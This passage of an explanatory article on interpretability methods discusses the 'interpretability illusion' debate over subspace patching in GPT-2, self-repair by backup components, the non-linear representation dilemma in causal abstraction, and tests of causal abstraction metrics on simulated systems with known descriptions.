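They also extended the argument to editing facts. In GPT-2 XL, they found directions that change where the model places the Eiffel Tower, and the effect again disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of each direction. They also showed that a popular method of editing a fact through a layer's weights is roughly equivalent to intervening on one direction. This could explain why such edits work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the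 model normally gets the fact from the edited layer.

### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed distributed alignment search, disagree with this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. (This is not the Wu who studied group multiplication.) They say the results are simply facts about how networks represent information. Natural activations usually vary in some directions that later layers ignore, so even a correct direction can have a disconnected part.

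The paper's main example is h₃ in the copying network, which everyone agrees is the right direction. It splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 using only the connected part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The correct direction appears to be an illusion because it loses 80% of its effect.

But this depends on how the researcher scales the connected part. Makelov and colleagues patch along the line it defines, after rescaling it to length 1. The output is then exactly 5, and h₃ passes. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that this rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but here it removes the illusion. The connected part of the misleading direction lies along the same line, so it also gives 5 when rescaled. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect and the correct one only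 20%, so neither version can be used to distinguish the correct direction from the misleading one in this network. In GPT-2 the output matrix has hundreds of connected dimensions, so the connected parts of two directions can lie along different lines, which gives the test more to distinguish.

Makelov and colleagues call the distinction in the copying network artificial, because rotating the hidden layer can make the misleading direction the one that carries the signal. They note that a similar rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix an MLP's activations with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model.

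Wu and colleagues also object to the measure. GPT-2 does the task with over 90% accuracy, so they regard a patch that switches 4.2% of answers as having found nothing. They note that lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would remove about half of the model's preference without affecting its behaviour. Percentages can mislead in this way when the preference is small, but GPT-2's average preference for the right name is about 33 to 1. Removing 46.7% of the log-odds leaves roughly 6 to 1, which is a substantial change even if the answer stays the same. As Makelov and colleagues argue, three components with effects of this size could together switch the answer.

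The reply is more convincing about the fact-recall experiment, where the search trained a direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Any model that can output both answers will probably have a direction that switches them, so finding one is weak evidence of how the model recalls facts. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on different ones.

When they repeated the experiment on names, they got nearly the same results, with 4% of swaps succeeding in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. So the two teams agree about where the signal is, and disagree mostly about what to call the effect in the MLP. For testing a formula, the decisive evidence is that replacing the whole MLP activation doesn't push the model towards the other name. A formula for how GPT-2 normally uses name position shouldn't include that MLP, whatever effect patching its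 individual directions can have.

### When the network compensates

A test can also fail because the researcher changed too little. In the same replication, Wu and colleagues looked for name position in each attention head of the layer where the signal emerges. Swaps in any single head succeeded 0% of the time, compared with about 48% for swaps in the layer's combined attention output. Swaps in the two heads that earlier work had singled out, taken together, succeeded less than 20% of the time. A researcher who tested one head at a time might have wrongly rejected a formula for name position.

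In self-repair, later components change what they do in response to an ablation. Makelov and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by McGrath and colleagues that components of large language models can look unimportant when patched, because normally dormant backups become active. GPT-2 has some backup attention heads that can partly take over copying the name. This error is the opposite of the subspace illusion, in which a dormant pathway makes a false cause look real.

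Suppose a component writes a = 2v to the output, and a backup reads a separate copy of v and adds 0.8(2v − a). Normally a equals 2v, so the backup adds nothing. With v = 5, the output is 10. The formula predicts that ablating the component will reduce the output by 10, but the backup then adds 8, so the output falls by only 2. Regressing observed changes on predicted changes would give a slope of 0.2, as if the formula overstated the effect fivefold.

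To detect self-repair, the researcher can record the later components before and after the ablation and check whether any of them change to offset it. The researcher can also freeze the backup at its original value of zero. The output then falls by the full 10, so the formula was right about the component's direct contribution, but it would still give the wrong prediction for the whole network after an ablation. Freezing the backup also creates an off-distribution state, because the network never leaves the backup inactive when the component is missing.

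### Almost any algorithm passes if the map is free

Testing an algorithm by causal abstraction requires a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. Sutter and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, argue that a powerful enough nonlinear map can make any algorithm fit a network, given some further assumptions. Grant and colleagues think this raises the question of what we can learn from nonlinear interventions.

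A tiny example shows how this can happen. A network stores two inputs, each 0 or 1, in two neurons and outputs 1 only if both are 1. Someone proposes that the network first works out whether the inputs differ, and then outputs 1 if the first input is 1 and they don't differ. This algorithm always gives the right answer, and a map can translate every state of the network into its variables:

| Activations | Do the inputs differ? | First input | Output |
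|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | No | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | No | 1 | 1 |

Suppose we now take the value of "do the inputs differ?" from a run on 0, 0 and put it into a run on 1, 0. The variable becomes "no" while the first input stays 1, and the map translates this combination into the activations 1, 1. The network then outputs 1, as the algorithm predicts. Every other swap also gives the predicted output, so the algorithm gets a perfect score, even though the map compares the inputs and the network never needs to.

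Restricting the map prevents this. A linear map would have to express "do the inputs differ?" as a weighted sum of the two activations plus a constant. If that sum is 0 for (0, 0) and 1 for both (0, 1) and (1, 0), it has to be 2 for (1, 1), where it should be 0, so the false algorithm fails. But a network may store some quantities nonlinearly, and a test that uses a linear map would then reject a true description. Linearity doesn't guarantee that a description is true either, since the misleading direction in GPT-2's MLP was linear.

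Another safeguard is to test the map on inputs that were not used to fit it, as Wu and colleagues recommended for the facts. This exposes a map that has only memorised states, but a flexible map that has learned to compute the algorithm itself could still succeed on new inputs. A researcher could check for this by fitting the same kind of map to a network with random weights. If the algorithm passes there too, its success is weak evidence about the trained network.

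Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, suggest further restrictions. They assign each low-level variable to at most one variable of the description. This also rules out the map above, because "do the inputs differ?" would use up both neurons. They also change several variables at once and disturb the parts of the system that the description leaves out. They acknowledge that these steps reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

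### Checking the measures on known systems

Researchers rarely know the true description of a trained network, so they can't easily tell whether a measure of success is reliable. Méloux and colleagues therefore tested more than thirty measures on ten simulated systems with known descriptions. The systems include a gas, predators and prey, a microprocessor, and a small transformer whose weights a compiler had set to run a known program. For each system, they built a correct description and some deliberately wrong ones.

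Every score ran from 0 (no error) to 1 (maximum error). A measure passed if a correct description scored at most 0.10 and a wrong one at least 0.15. Measures based on causal abstraction distinguished correct descriptions from wrong ones most reliably. R², squared error, probing accuracy and the other measures that involve no internal interventions were not reliable.

The team also proposed a measure called the causal abstraction error. To compute it, they intervene on the system and the description in matching ways, then average the difference between the results. In the full version, they also disturb variables that the description omits, since leaving them out implies that they don't matter. The table shows what this adds, using six small systems with subtly wrong descriptions. It lists whether each measure gave significantly different scores to the right and wrong descriptions over 100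 runs.

| Error in the description | Interchange accuracy | Abstraction error, omitted variables left alone | Full abstraction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits a resource that scales the output | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Omits a backup path | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Wrong value for an intermediate step | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| Treats a side effect as a cause | Detected | Detected | Detected |
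| Wrong only for states that never arise | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Omits the effect of an intermediate step | Missed | Detected | Detected |

In the first case, the wrong description scored near 0 when the team left the omitted resource alone and near 1 when they disturbed it, which is close to the largest possible difference.

In the third case, the system computes m = 2x and then z = m + 3, while the wrong description has m = 3x and z = (2/3)m + 3. Both give z = 2x + 3, so no natural data can distinguish them. Setting m to 6 distinguishes them, because the system gives 9 and the description predicts 7. Swapping m between two runs doesn't help, because each version receives its own value of m from the other run, so both still give the same z.

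The other results for interchange accuracy are harder to explain. Swaps between natural runs can't produce a state that never arises, so they should have missed the fifth error. They should have detected the sixth, because swapping the step changes the system's output, but the description predicts no change. The results may therefore depend on how the team implemented the measure.

A test that disturbs omitted variables can also penalise a description that is right about normal operation. In the copying network of Makelov and colleagues, the natural description is that h₃ carries x to the output. This leaves out h₂, which is zero on every natural input. Setting h₂ to 1 raises the output by 2, so the full measure would count an error. That error matters only if the researcher wants a formula for how the network would respond in any state, rather than for what it normally does.

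For most of the systems, about 30 interventions were enough to detect a wrong description almost every time, although the gas needed more. Rarer errors require more interventions. In the compiled transformer, the wrong description failed on one input in ℓ, where ℓ was the length of the input sequence, and the team calculated that detecting it with 95% probability takes about 2.5ℓ interventions. For very rare errors the factor is closer to 3, so detecting an error that affects one input in a thousand would take about 3,000 interventions.

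These results are encouraging, but the tests were easier than testing a formula on a trained language model. The team built the maps by hand and already knew they were right. Eight of the ten systems had no omitted variables to disturb, so most of the evidence for that step comes from the small constructed cases. The comparisons over 100 runs used a correct description of each system as a reference. A researcher with a single formula for a trained network has no such reference and has to judge the formula's score against a fixed threshold.
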